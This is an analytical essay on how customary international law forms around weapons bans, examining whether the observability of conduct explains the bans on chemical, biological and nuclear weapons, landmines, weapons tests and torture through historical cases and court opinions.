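Iran complained to the UN in late 1983 that Iraq was using gas in the war they had been fighting since 1980. In March 1984 the Secretary-General sent four specialists to Iran, who confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun, a nerve agent. The president of the Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons on the members' behalf but did not say who had used them. In March 1986, after a further mission, the Council's members publicly named Iraqi forces for the first time and accused them of violating the Protocol.

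In the year after the first UN finding, several governments responded by setting up the Australia Group to coordinate controls on exports of chemicals and equipment. The UN's procedure for investigating alleged attacks also grew out of the Iraqi cases, according to *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*. But Iraq faced few consequences for the attacks, partly because many governments did not want revolutionary Iran to win.

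On 16 March 1988 Iraqi forces used mustard gas and nerve agents to attack Halabja, an Iraqi city that pro-Iranian Kurdish fighters had taken. *The Current State of Customary International Law* (Lorenzat, 2018) gives the death toll as about 5,000, most of them civilians. On 9 May the Security Council unanimously condemned the continued use of gas in the Iran–Iraq war and told "both sides" to refrain in future, as the Protocol required. It repeated the condemnation in August, but the minutes of that session record no debate, so nobody can tell whether members thought they were also condemning a government for gassing its own citizens. This matters because the Protocol was written for wars between its parties.

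Clearer legal statements came in September, after further gas attacks on Kurdish villages. The US State Department acknowledged doubts about whether the Protocol covered internal conflicts, but said that gassing civilians in one would violate customary law regardless. Iraq denied the charges and reaffirmed its commitment to the Protocol. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia relied on this exchange in its 1995 finding on civil wars. Lorenzat thinks the judges drew a universal rule too quickly from five paragraphs of evidence.

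Iraq's gas attacks count against the observability argument. UN investigators established that Iraq was using gas, but the attacks continued for years before anyone imposed a serious penalty, and at first no one in the Security Council even named Iraq as the attacker. Other states could protest because they knew about the attacks, but their interests in the war decided how strongly they protested.

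Public attacks can even damage a ban, because silence about known conduct can count as acceptance. If governments had said nothing about Iraq's gas attacks, their silence would have been good evidence that using gas was lawful. Governments responded weakly and late, but they consistently treated the attacks as breaches.

### Ghouta, 2013

Rockets carrying sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013. UN inspectors were already in the city to investigate earlier allegations. They reached the area within days and reported on 16 September that sarin had killed and injured people there, including civilians. The inspectors had no mandate to say who fired the rockets. Syria's government denied responsibility and blamed its opponents. Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, called the attack a war crime.

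Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention at the time of the Ghouta attack. It was a party to the Geneva Protocol, but the terms of that treaty applied only between parties, and Syria was fighting rebels. Lorenzat concludes that no treaty on chemical weapons covered the attack. Governments that condemned it as unlawful therefore needed a rule from outside those treaties, which makes Ghouta a better test of custom than Ethiopia. Joyce (2014), in *Dulce et Decorum*, takes the usual view that this rule was custom derived from the Protocol.

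Politicians at the time were less exact. A French senator said that Syria had broken the 1925 Protocol itself. President Obama said that governments representing 98% of the world's population had passed a treaty forbidding the use of chemical weapons. *Obama's Bizarre New Theory of Customary International Law*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that custom depends on how many states accept a rule, not on how many people live in them. In the comments, lawyers disagreed about whether the Protocol covered civil wars. One participant could find only two states, Britain and Germany, that had said it did, and contrasted them with the 80 that voted in 1969 for a UN resolution describing the Protocol's rule as one for international conflicts.

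In December 2013 the UN General Assembly condemned the use of chemical weapons in Syria as "prohibited under international law", by 127 votes to 13 with 47 abstentions. States that voted against or abstained complained that the text was politicised or selective, or that it interfered in Syria's affairs. Lorenzat finds the number of abstentions surprising and accepts that a vote against such a resolution may reflect a different legal conviction. That is unlikely here, because none of the reasons these states gave was a defence of using chemical weapons.

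Attributing attacks again took longer than detecting them. In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW to identify those responsible for later attacks in Syria. The team attributed chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 to Syrian government forces, and in October 2017 it also attributed a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun to them. Russia blocked the renewal of the team's mandate that autumn. *Chemical Weapons and Non-State Actors* notes that states have condemned such attacks unanimously and in strong terms, although the legal basis for their statements is "not immediately apparent".

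### Why a denial supports the rule

Governments accused of using chemical weapons helped the ban by denying the accusation or claiming an exception. Under the Nicaragua judgment of 1986 and the International Law Commission's commentary, claiming an exception confirms a rule, and a denial at least limits how much a breach weakens it.

Italy's plea of reprisal is the clearest example. A reprisal needs an excuse only because the act would otherwise be illegal, so SIPRI reads the plea as an implicit admission that the use of gas was banned. Italy also wrote that the Protocol's parties had recognised a prohibition already "embodied in international law". It thus placed the ban in the wider law, which partly answers the worry that states were talking only about a treaty. The League's committee rejected Italy's excuse, and other governments did not take up the idea that a state could answer ordinary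 war crimes with gas, so the exception for reprisals became narrower than before.

Iraq's admission in July 1988 fits the same pattern. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, conceded that Iraq had used gas and said that Iran had done so first. He was appealing to the right to retaliate in kind, which many parties to the Protocol had reserved, and assuming that first use would have been wrong.

A sceptic can reply that governments deny disgraceful conduct whether or not it is illegal. SIPRI quotes the lawyer Greenspan, who argued that false accusations of gas warfare could not be slanderous if gas were a lawful weapon. But an accusation of lawful cruelty can also ruin a reputation. SIPRI's better answer is that motives don't settle the matter. Fear of retaliation or disgrace is an ordinary reason for governments to obey the law, and a government can hold back out of fear while also believing that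 the law requires it to. Still, a bare denial is weak evidence that a government believes gas is illegal. Iraq's promise to respect the Protocol is much better evidence, because Iraq was stating what it took the rule to be.

Some of the most useful statements came from states with no treaty duty. Egypt denied using gas during its intervention in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s, and Yemen was not a party to the Protocol. Few governments reacted officially and the UN took no action. But the British Foreign Office called such use "a clear breach of generally accepted rules of conduct", and the United States, also not yet a party to the Protocol, said that lethal gas was clearly contrary to international law. This time the ICRC publicly condemned the attacks twice. In Vietnam the United States used tear gas and herbicides. It claimed the ban did not cover them but accepted that lethal chemicals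 would be illegal.

These exchanges carry more legal weight than the louder outcry over Ethiopia. By SIPRI's test, violations would have destroyed the customary rule if states had used gas repeatedly, in a substantial share of the wars where it would have helped them. By 1973 SIPRI could name only four wars since 1925 with significant chemical attacks, including the disputed attacks in Vietnam.

### The stockpiles that everyone knew about

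The idea that governments could police use more easily than possession is old. In the winter of 1932–33, a committee of experts at the League's disarmament conference reported that a ban on preparing for chemical war would be impossible to enforce in practice. The British delegate explained that alcohol yields ethylene, which leads to the glycol in antifreeze, and that a further step produces thiodiglycol, from which a factory can make mustard gas. Inspectors would have to enter the whole chemical industry and would expose its trade secrets. Even then, large stocks alone would not prove that a government intended to use them in war.

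The same experts did draw up a workable procedure for alleged attacks. An urgent commission would collect evidence on the spot, because some agents leave traces for only a few hours and others can be proved only by examining the victims. Their reasoning is close to the observability argument, but they were considering how to enforce a treaty and did not discuss how custom forms.

The two largest arsenals of the twentieth century were nevertheless no secret. The US Congress debated and funded American chemical weapons. President Nixon renounced the first use of lethal chemical weapons in 1969 but kept the stock for retaliation. Western governments took it for granted that the Soviet Union had such weapons too, though outsiders were badly wrong about the size of its arsenal. In December 1987 Moscow announced that its stock did not exceed 50,000 tonnes, and some Western estimates had been several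 times higher. The two powers later declared about 68,000 tonnes between them, more than nine-tenths of the total that eight states declared to the OPCW.

Governments condemned these arsenals as dangerous and immoral and negotiated for years to abolish them, but they do not seem to have called them illegal under general law. In a 1973 note on a Soviet trial of Japanese servicemen accused of preparing and using germ weapons, SIPRI wrote that neither the Protocol nor general international law prohibited preparing for chemical or biological warfare. In January 1989, after the Iraqi attacks, 149 states met in Paris. They condemned the use of chemical weapons, reaffirmed the Protocol, and called for a convention that would ban development, production and stockpiling. They treated the ban on use as existing law and the ban on possession as something still to be agreed.

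Iraq's stockpile was also public knowledge before 1991, since UN specialists had documented the chemical weapons it fired. In April 1990 Saddam Hussein boasted of these weapons and threatened to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq, and other governments denounced the threat. After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq in Resolution 687 to give up its chemical and biological weapons. The Council referred to Iraq's duties under the Protocol when it mentioned the threats to use them, but it imposed disarmament by its own authority. It often gives orders without citing the law behind them, so the resolution's wording is only modest evidence that Iraq's possession had been lawful until then.

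Syria's case shows the same division between use and possession. In July 2012 a Syrian foreign ministry spokesman said that the country's chemical weapons were in secure storage and would be used only against external aggression. The ministry then tried to soften the admission by adding "if any". Obama warned the next month that moving or using the weapons would cross a red line for the United States, but he did not claim that Syria broke the law by having them. After the Ghouta attack, the Security Council described the use of chemical weapons as a serious violation of international law in Resolution 2118. To prohibit possession, the Council had to decide that Syria "shall not" develop, produce, stockpile or retain them. Syria joined the Convention around the same time.

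In discussing the American case against Syria in 2013, the Opinio Juris post argued that ratification by 96% of states must be enough to make the Convention's ban on use customary. But those states also ratified the ban on possession, which is in the same article. If ratification were enough, Syria's stockpile would have been illegal before anyone fired a rocket, and the officials whom the post quotes did not say so. The number of ratifications therefore can't explain by itself why lawyers treat the two bans differently.

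The accused governments also treated use and possession differently. Iraq denied gassing Kurds in 1988 but boasted of its chemical arsenal in 1990. Syria half-admitted a stockpile in 2012 but denied an attack in 2013. The boasts had an obvious military purpose, since announcing a stockpile can deter an enemy. But a government that expected others to condemn the stockpile as illegal would have had more reason to hide it.

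### What is left of the argument

Secrecy cannot explain why nobody called the American, Soviet, Iraqi or Syrian stockpiles illegal, because other governments knew about them. Some had strong reasons to object, such as the NATO states that faced Soviet chemical troops. By the Commission's test for silence, these governments' failure to claim a breach is some evidence that they accepted possession as lawful. Before 1993 there was a good deal of evidence about possession, and it pointed against a customary ban, so the argument is wrong to assume that such evidence was lacking.

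A defender of the argument could answer that stored weapons had injured nobody and so did not call for a legal protest, and that states with their own arsenals, or with a reserved right to retaliate, would be unlikely to denounce others for having chemical weapons. Both points are plausible, but neither depends on whether anyone could see the weapons, so they support a rival explanation.

The argument holds up better for use. In each of the three conflicts, other states learned of the attacks, and the accused government denied them or claimed an exception. Because the attacks were visible, governments had the chance to state the rule, even when their interests led them to state it weakly.

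Known stockpiles also strengthened the evidence for a ban on use. The United States probably had the greatest capacity for chemical war, had little to fear from others' arsenals, and was not bound by the Protocol until 1975. It still fought three major wars without using lethal gas. Other states knew it had the weapons, so they could tell that its restraint was a choice. SIPRI considered this restraint indispensable to the customary ban, even though it found official American statements deliberately ambiguous.

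Secrecy may matter more now than it did during the Cold War. The declared stocks are gone, and inspectors have never checked the stockpiles that other governments still suspect, such as North Korea's. If a customary ban on possession has been forming since the 1990s, much of the evidence for it would have to come from states like North Korea. Visibility may therefore help to explain why such a ban is hard to establish today, but it does not explain why there was none when the largest arsenals were public.

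## Is it enough that everyone can see the conduct?

Governments knew about the American and Soviet chemical arsenals for decades without calling them illegal, so visible conduct does not always lead to a ban. Nuclear weapons are a harder test of the observability argument, because both the weapons and the restraint are public. The five nuclear powers recognised by the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) declare having them, and everyone knows that no state has used one in war since August 1945. If visible restraint were enough, custom should by now forbid their use, but in 1996 the International Court of Justice found that it did not.

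### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, which does not bind states the way a judgment binds the parties to a case. The opinion considers treaties first and then custom.

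Many treaties limited nuclear weapons without banning their use by every state. Some, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty, restricted who could make or possess them. Others kept them out of Antarctica, outer space and the seabed, and a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Before there was any general agreement that nobody may use nuclear weapons, most governments had promised by treaty not to acquire them. States dealt with gas in the opposite order.

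States that thought any use illegal argued that the limits in these treaties, taken together, pointed to an emerging complete ban. Their opponents answered that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had accepted possession by five states, and that accepting a state's possession of a weapon amounts to recognising that the state may sometimes use it. The Court thought the treaties on possession and testing could be seen as "foreshadowing" a general ban on use, but held that they did not contain one.

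In 1967 the Treaty of Tlatelolco made Latin America a nuclear-free zone, and the five nuclear powers later promised not to use nuclear weapons against its parties. Four of them qualified the promise. Britain, for example, said it would be free to reconsider if a party committed aggression with a nuclear power's support, and France preserved its full right of self-defence. The Court also noted that none of the treaty's parties objected. Because they knew of these public statements, which directly concerned their own safety, their silence is fair evidence under the International Law Commission's test that they accepted some uses as lawful, which counts against a ban.

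The states that wanted a ban relied on half a century of consistent non-use of nuclear weapons. They took it as evidence of *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires a practice, among the governments that had the weapons. The nuclear powers and some of their allies did not dispute the record. They said that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence against an attack on their vital security interests, and that the only reason nobody had used one since 1945 was that the circumstances that might justify it had fortunately not arisen. The Court declined to judge deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by threatening a nuclear reply. It found states "profoundly divided" on whether non-use expressed *opinio juris*, and so could not find that such a belief existed.

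The reason for states' restraint was unclear in the *Lotus* case, but in 1996 the states that had refrained gave a reason other than legal duty.

The General Assembly's resolutions were the best evidence of a legal conviction against nuclear weapons. The first, in 1961, declared their use a violation of the UN Charter, and the Assembly repeated its content year after year. The Court accepted that such resolutions can help to prove custom even though they do not bind anyone, but it found that these fell short for two reasons. First, substantial numbers of states had voted against several of them or abstained. Second, the 1961 text applied general rules of war to nuclear weapons, and the Court inferred that the Assembly knew of no specific rule it could have cited instead.

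The second reason is weaker, because governments often explain an existing rule by the principles behind it, and the states that relied on the resolutions said the Assembly had done only that. The votes are a stronger objection. Schwebel writes in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* that the 1961 resolution passed by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions, and that four of the five nuclear powers voted against it. He thought that repeating such resolutions in the face of strong opposition showed only that they were ineffective. The Court saw an *opinio juris* against nuclear weapons beginning to form, but held that the continuing strong attachment to deterrence was holding it back.

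According to the United Nations' summary of the opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges voted 11 to 3 that neither custom nor treaty contained a comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons as such. They split seven to seven on whether using them would "generally" break the law of armed conflict, and the President's casting vote decided that it would. The same paragraph of the opinion left open whether use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. A campaigner who helped to bring the question to the Court argues in the Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the real majority on general illegality was ten to four, since three judges voted no only because they wanted a ban without exceptions.

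Customary law may condemn nearly every realistic use of a nuclear weapon, because armies may not attack civilians or cause unnecessary suffering with any weapon. In 1996 it lacked a rule specific to nuclear weapons, comparable to the Red Cross study's Rule 74 on gas. A gas attack is unlawful whatever its target, but a government planning a nuclear strike can still argue that the circumstances make it lawful.

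The campaign for a specific rule then returned to treaties. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in January 2021, bans both use and possession. More than 70 states have joined it, none of them with nuclear weapons. In June 2021 NATO's leaders said at their Brussels summit that they did not accept any argument that the treaty reflected or helped develop customary law. In *The NATO Brussels Communiqué*, published by a think tank that favours deterrence, Grant (2021) cites the alliance's continuing reliance on nuclear weapons as a reason to conclude that no new rule has arisen. The alliance already relied on them in 1996, and it has since made its legal view more explicit.

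### Why the practice of some states weighs more

Well over half the world's governments have at some time voted against nuclear weapons, but those votes did not settle the matter, because a customary rule depends partly on which states support it. The Court said in its 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf that the practice behind a new rule must include that of states "whose interests are specially affected".

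Henckaerts (2005), who headed the Red Cross project, explains its method in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*. He writes that if all the specially affected states follow a practice, a majority of other states need not take an active part, provided they acquiesce. If the specially affected states do not accept the practice, it cannot become a general customary rule, although their acceptance need not be unanimous. For blinding lasers, he counts the states that were developing them among the specially affected, even though other states might become the victims.

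A lone persistent objector exempts only itself, but when specially affected states object together, no general rule forms. Schwebel relied on this difference when he wrote that nuclear deterrence was not the practice of "a lone and secondary persistent objector" but of five major powers, supported for almost fifty years by allies who sheltered under their protection. He claimed only that so much contrary practice prevented a legal conviction against nuclear weapons from forming, not that all other states had therefore agreed the weapons were lawful.

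The Court did not use the phrase "specially affected" in its paragraphs on nuclear custom, though its result fits the idea. The rule on deliberate abstention also provides a simpler reason for giving extra weight to states that hold a weapon. Switzerland has no nuclear weapons, so its not using them is not restraint. Only a handful of states have ever been able to choose whether to use nuclear weapons, so only their conduct can supply the physical practice behind a ban on use, though other states can contribute statements and votes.

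Lawyers disagree about which states count as specially affected. Heller (2018), in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*, notes that neither the Court nor scholars had developed the doctrine systematically, although the United States relied on it to claim a privileged role for itself and other powerful states. *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, published in TWAILR, a journal of Third World approaches to international law, reports that the jurist Theodor Meron identified the specially affected states in the law of war with nuclear and major military powers. It contrasts his view with that of the Indian scholar B. S. Chimni, who argues that the doctrine keeps international law under the control of powerful states. Sulaiman (2025) would instead use the doctrine to argue for the interests of the Global South.

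A more limited criticism accepts the doctrine but counts more states as specially affected. *Can Five Treaty Violators and Two Non-Parties Keep a Treaty Rule from Becoming Custom?*, a 2014 post on the blog Arms Control Law, agrees that specially affected states are those with the opportunity to engage in a practice. It argues that nuclear powers are not the only states to have had the opportunity to disarm, because several others began weapons programmes and then gave them up. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs and dismantling them by 1991. On this view, the conduct of South Africa and of the states that stopped earlier is evidence about possession.

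States harmed by a weapon also have a good claim to be called specially affected. The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, filed a written statement with the Court in the nuclear weapons case. Henckaerts counts both states that need humanitarian aid and states that often provide it as specially affected by the rules on aid. But treating victims as specially affected would not by itself produce a ban, because on his account a rule also needs the acceptance of the states that have the weapon. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Headcounts* argues that dissent by specially affected states matters most while a rule is forming, because the Court's formula requires these states to converge.

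The doctrine also works in favour of some bans. Because the United States was known to possess both gas and nuclear weapons, its conduct carried special weight on both. It used that weight to support a ban on lethal gas and to resist one on nuclear weapons.

### Anti-personnel mines

Very few states have nuclear weapons, whereas anti-personnel mines, which a person's step or touch sets off, are cheap and common, and their effects are plain to see. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines and has 162 member states. Visible harm and broad membership might seem enough for a customary ban on use.

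The Red Cross study did not find a customary ban on anti-personnel mines. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Landmines (Rules 81–83)*, state as custom that anyone who uses landmines must take particular care to minimise their indiscriminate effects. For anti-personnel mines, this rule applies to states that have not yet adopted a total ban, which implies that these states may still use them. The study did describe an emerging duty to eliminate the mines eventually. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law also takes the view that general law currently limits how armies use mines but does not prohibit the weapon, and that the Ottawa ban binds only the states that joined.

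The states that stayed outside the Convention explain much of this result. They include China, Russia and the United States (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*). India, Israel, Myanmar and North Korea are also among the 35 outsiders, according to *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, an AFP report published by Boursorama. Several of these states have large armies or disputed borders and have used mines or kept the option of using them. Countries with mined fields are specially affected too, and many of them joined, but the rule needed both groups to accept it.

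The laying of mines is also less visible than the harm they do. Unlike a gas shell, a mine may lie in a field for decades, and whoever finds the victim may not know which army laid it or when. Of the 54 countries and territories where Human Rights Watch reports casualties in 2025, 39 are parties to the Convention. A death there is often the result of an old war rather than a present breach.

Five states have left the treaty. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, dates the withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to 27 December 2025, Finland's to 10 January 2026 and Poland's to 20 February 2026. They were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history and, according to Abramson (2026) in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited the threat from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By November 2026 Poland appeared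 to be producing or developing anti-personnel mines, and Finland, Latvia and Lithuania had said they intended to develop or acquire them.

These withdrawals offer a rare answer to Baxter's problem, the difficulty of telling whether treaty parties obey a general rule or only their treaty. Once the treaty stopped binding them, four of the five states moved towards having the mines again, so their earlier restraint looks like compliance with the Convention and not with a wider duty. The evidence is limited, since these are only five states on the edge of a major war, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the Convention during the same reporting period. The nearness of war doesn't make the evidence irrelevant, though, because a ban that mattered only in peacetime would be of little use as a rule of war.

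Responses to the withdrawals were cautious about the law. The president of the Convention regretted Poland's decision on producing and using mines and called it "an unfortunate reversal", according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. MAG asked the departing states to keep upholding the treaty's norms as non-parties. Both assumed that the treaty no longer binds these governments, and neither accused them of breaking a customary ban. Droege and Brehm (2025), writing as lawyers for the Red Cross in *Anti-personnel mines*, went further and warned that efforts to abandon the Convention undermine the international rule of law. But their warning concerns the effect of leaving, and they did not claim that a state's obligations stay the same after it leaves.

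In July 2025 Ukraine's government announced that it would suspend the Convention while it fought Russia. Human Rights Watch replies that the Convention does not allow suspension, least of all during a war, and accuses Ukraine of violating it by making, acquiring and using mines, some of them delivered by drone. Russia has used mines far more widely, but Human Rights Watch lists it with Iran, Myanmar and North Korea as a user outside the Convention. Particular Russian minefields may still break the general rules that protect civilians, but the accusation of using a forbidden weapon depends on whether the user is a party to the Convention.

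### Nuclear explosions and anti-satellite tests

For some weapons, states have focused on restricting tests, a step between making and using them. A government can design a nuclear warhead in a closed laboratory, but it has to set off an explosion to test the design at full power. A missile that can destroy satellites looks much like other missiles until it hits a satellite. Restrictions on such tests do not stop a state from possessing the weapon, but they limit how far it can develop one without other states noticing.

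| Test | What outsiders can detect | What may stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion in the air | A double flash of light, low-frequency sound and radioactive dust | Who did it |
| Nuclear explosion underground | Seismic waves and sometimes leaking radioactive gas | Whether a very small event was nuclear |
| Missile strike on a satellite | The heat of the launch and a cloud of fragments in orbit | Whether a missile that missed was aimed at a satellite |

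An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake slides one block of rock past another, so the explosion sends out relatively strong compression waves and weak surface waves. Seismologists compare the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. To show that a blast was nuclear, they look for radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep through cracks and travel on the wind. A global network of more than 300 stations, built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, also monitors sound in the oceans and the atmosphere. It detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although the yield was probably less than a kiloton.

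The network can miss a small device fired inside a large cavity, which muffles the seismic signal. In February 2026 the United States accused China of holding a secret test in June 2020 and of using this method to hide its tests. China denied it, and the head of the treaty's organisation said that the network had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear test explosion. Detecting an explosion in the air also may not reveal who caused it. No government has admitted causing the double flash that an American satellite recorded near southern Africa in September 1979.

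The first general restriction on nuclear testing, the 1963 treaty, covered only tests that other states could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections. France and China did not join and went on testing in the air. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, and Australia argued that such tests already broke a customary rule. The Court never decided the point, because France announced that it would stop. The fallout was measurable and the testing states were known, but Judge Petrén, in a separate opinion, did not find that the many states where it had landed had generally protested to the nuclear powers that the tests broke customary law.

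The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban every nuclear explosion, but it is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. Nearly 180 states have ratified, and only North Korea has announced a test this century. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers said that a test explosion would defeat the treaty's purpose. That wording refers to the duty a state takes on by signing a treaty, which is weaker than being bound by it. When India and Pakistan, neither of which had signed, tested in 1998, the Security Council condemned the tests and demanded that they stop, but it did not say that either state had broken a customary rule.

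Some scholars have argued that custom forbids nuclear test explosions or soon will. Nuclear-armed governments usually call their restraint a moratorium, a voluntary pause that they may end. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered officials to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and President Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing tests. The American energy secretary soon said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Neither leader spoke as though a general legal duty prevented such explosions, although neither country had carried one out for more than thirty years.

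Restraint on anti-satellite tests is much newer. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules. Radars can follow such fragments and trace their orbits back to the point of the collision, and missile-warning satellites can detect where the weapon was launched. Russia admitted the test the next day and denied that it had endangered anyone. Other governments mostly called it reckless or irresponsible, terms that do not accuse Russia of breaking the law.

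In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of missiles fired at satellites from the ground, the sea or the air, and said it wanted the commitment to become an international norm. That December the General Assembly called on all states to make the same promise, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. More than 35 states have now done so. The resolution is not binding, and it does not cover possession of the missiles or tests that deliberately miss.

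Four countries have destroyed satellites in tests, and of these only the United States has made the pledge. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. If these four count as specially affected, the lack of support from three of them makes the vote of 155 states weaker evidence of custom than it looks. No government appears to claim that the restraint is already customary law, and most governments that support it call it a norm or a commitment. Scholars who discuss custom here generally treat it as something that might develop later.

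Both kinds of test partly fit the observability argument, since states that could not easily inspect each other's laboratories chose to restrict a step that others could observe. But neither restraint has become an accepted rule for every state, because the states able to test have either described their restraint as a policy or refused to promise it.

Visibility makes a legal record possible, but that record can be evidence against a ban. A nuclear deterrent works only if other governments know about it, so its owner has to make public both the weapon and its intention to use it in some circumstances. Nuclear states have repeated that position for decades and their allies have accepted it, which has done more to prevent a customary ban than secrecy could have.

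## Can customary law form against conduct that is hidden?

Almost all international lawyers accept that custom forbids biological warfare and torture, although outsiders rarely see either. This is a problem for the observability argument, as is the lack of a customary ban on using nuclear weapons even though nuclear restraint is public. Custom has been much slower to form on cyber operations, which governments also hide.

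### Biological weapons

Gas usually injures its victims within hours and near where it lands. Germs take days to make people ill, by which time the victims may have moved, and the same disease may already occur nearby. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health investigators at first suspected poor hygiene among the food handlers. They learned that the contamination was deliberate about a year later, after the commune's leader accused some of his followers.

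Japan's campaign in China is the only large-scale use of germ weapons by a state since 1925 that historians widely accept. In 1940 and 1941 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on several Chinese cities, including Ningbo and Changde. China accused Japan in 1942, but few foreign governments pursued the accusation. After the war the United States shielded the scientists responsible from prosecution in exchange for their data. It was 2002 before a Tokyo court accepted that the attacks had taken place.

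The best-known Cold War accusation of secret weapons use was probably mistaken. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading fungal toxins in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain and made people ill. The physical evidence Haig announced was a leaf and stem sample from Cambodia in which a laboratory had found the toxins. UN experts, who could not enter the areas concerned, reported in 1982 that they could neither prove nor dismiss the allegations. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues then found that spots of the yellow substance were largely pollen and matched the droppings of wild honeybees, which defecate in swarms. Other laboratories mostly failed to confirm the toxins, but the United States never withdrew the accusation.

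The alleged toxin attacks may never have happened, but the American and Soviet statements about them are still evidence of *opinio juris*. President Reagan told Congress in 1984 that the Soviet Union had broken both the Biological Weapons Convention and the customary law codified in the Geneva Protocol. Custom mattered to the argument because Laos and Afghanistan, two of the countries where the United States alleged use, had not joined the Protocol. The Soviet Union denied the attacks and did not claim a right to carry them out. Both governments thus treated the use of toxins as illegal. If nobody attacked, however, the episode contains no practice apart from the statements themselves.

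The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme from states that had strong reasons to look for it. It helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that held the official texts. Soon after signing the convention in 1972, it expanded its weapons work under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials raised the outbreak the next year, but for over a decade Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team later found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on a single day.

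The exposure of the Soviet programme added little to customary law on possession. The accusers relied on the Convention, which bound the Soviet Union, and the customary rule cited in Reagan's report covered only use.

Visible gas attacks may help explain how the ban on using biological weapons became custom with so few known uses. Governments that condemned Iraq's use of gas reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol as a whole, so a chemical attack led them to support the ban on using biological weapons too. If this inference is right, biological weapons are a weaker counterexample to the observability argument than they first appear.

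### Torture

Torture is a harder case because no offence that was easier to see prompted the protests. It usually happens in cells controlled by the torturer's own government, which denies it. Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990 and then fled to Senegal. Human rights researchers did not find the abandoned files of his political police until 2001. The files named more than 12,000 victims.

Belgium wanted Senegal either to prosecute Habré or to extradite him, and took the dispute to the International Court of Justice (2012). In its judgment, known as *Belgium v. Senegal*, the Court declared that the prohibition of torture is part of customary law and has become a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may not exempt themselves even by agreement. It said that the prohibition rested on widespread international practice and *opinio juris*, and gave three kinds of evidence:

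- The ban appears in international instruments of universal application, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, the Geneva Conventions of 1949, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 and a General Assembly resolution of 1975.
- Almost all states have introduced it into their domestic law.
- Governments and others regularly denounce acts of torture in national and international forums.

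The Court cited no instance of a government that could have tortured a prisoner and chose not to. It also did not estimate how many governments do torture, a figure that might have counted against finding a general practice.

The passage is weaker precedent than its wording suggests. Belgium and Senegal already agreed that torture is an international crime under customary law, so neither side tested the evidence. The Court had also ruled that it lacked jurisdiction over Belgium's separate claims under customary law, because the two governments had not been in dispute over them when Belgium filed its case. It decided the case under the 1984 Convention against Torture and held that Senegal's treaty duty to prosecute did not cover acts committed before June 1987, when the Convention took effect for Senegal.

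In 1980, a US federal appeals court had already reached a conclusion similar to the Court's in a lawsuit over a Paraguayan teenager whom a police official had tortured to death. The judges relied on UN declarations and national constitutions, and noted that nobody had shown them a government that claimed a right to torture. It is easier to find out whether a government claims such a right than whether its police torture people.

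### When statements count as practice

Hidden acts do not count as practice because other states must know of a practice for it to count, but what governments say about those acts is usually public. Under the United Nations commentary on custom, practice may sometimes consist entirely of verbal acts, such as diplomatic protests, and there is no general hierarchy between words and physical conduct. The commentary also allows the same document to be used as evidence of both practice and *opinio juris*, provided that each element is examined separately. For example, a national court's decision can be an instance of practice and also state that custom requires the result.

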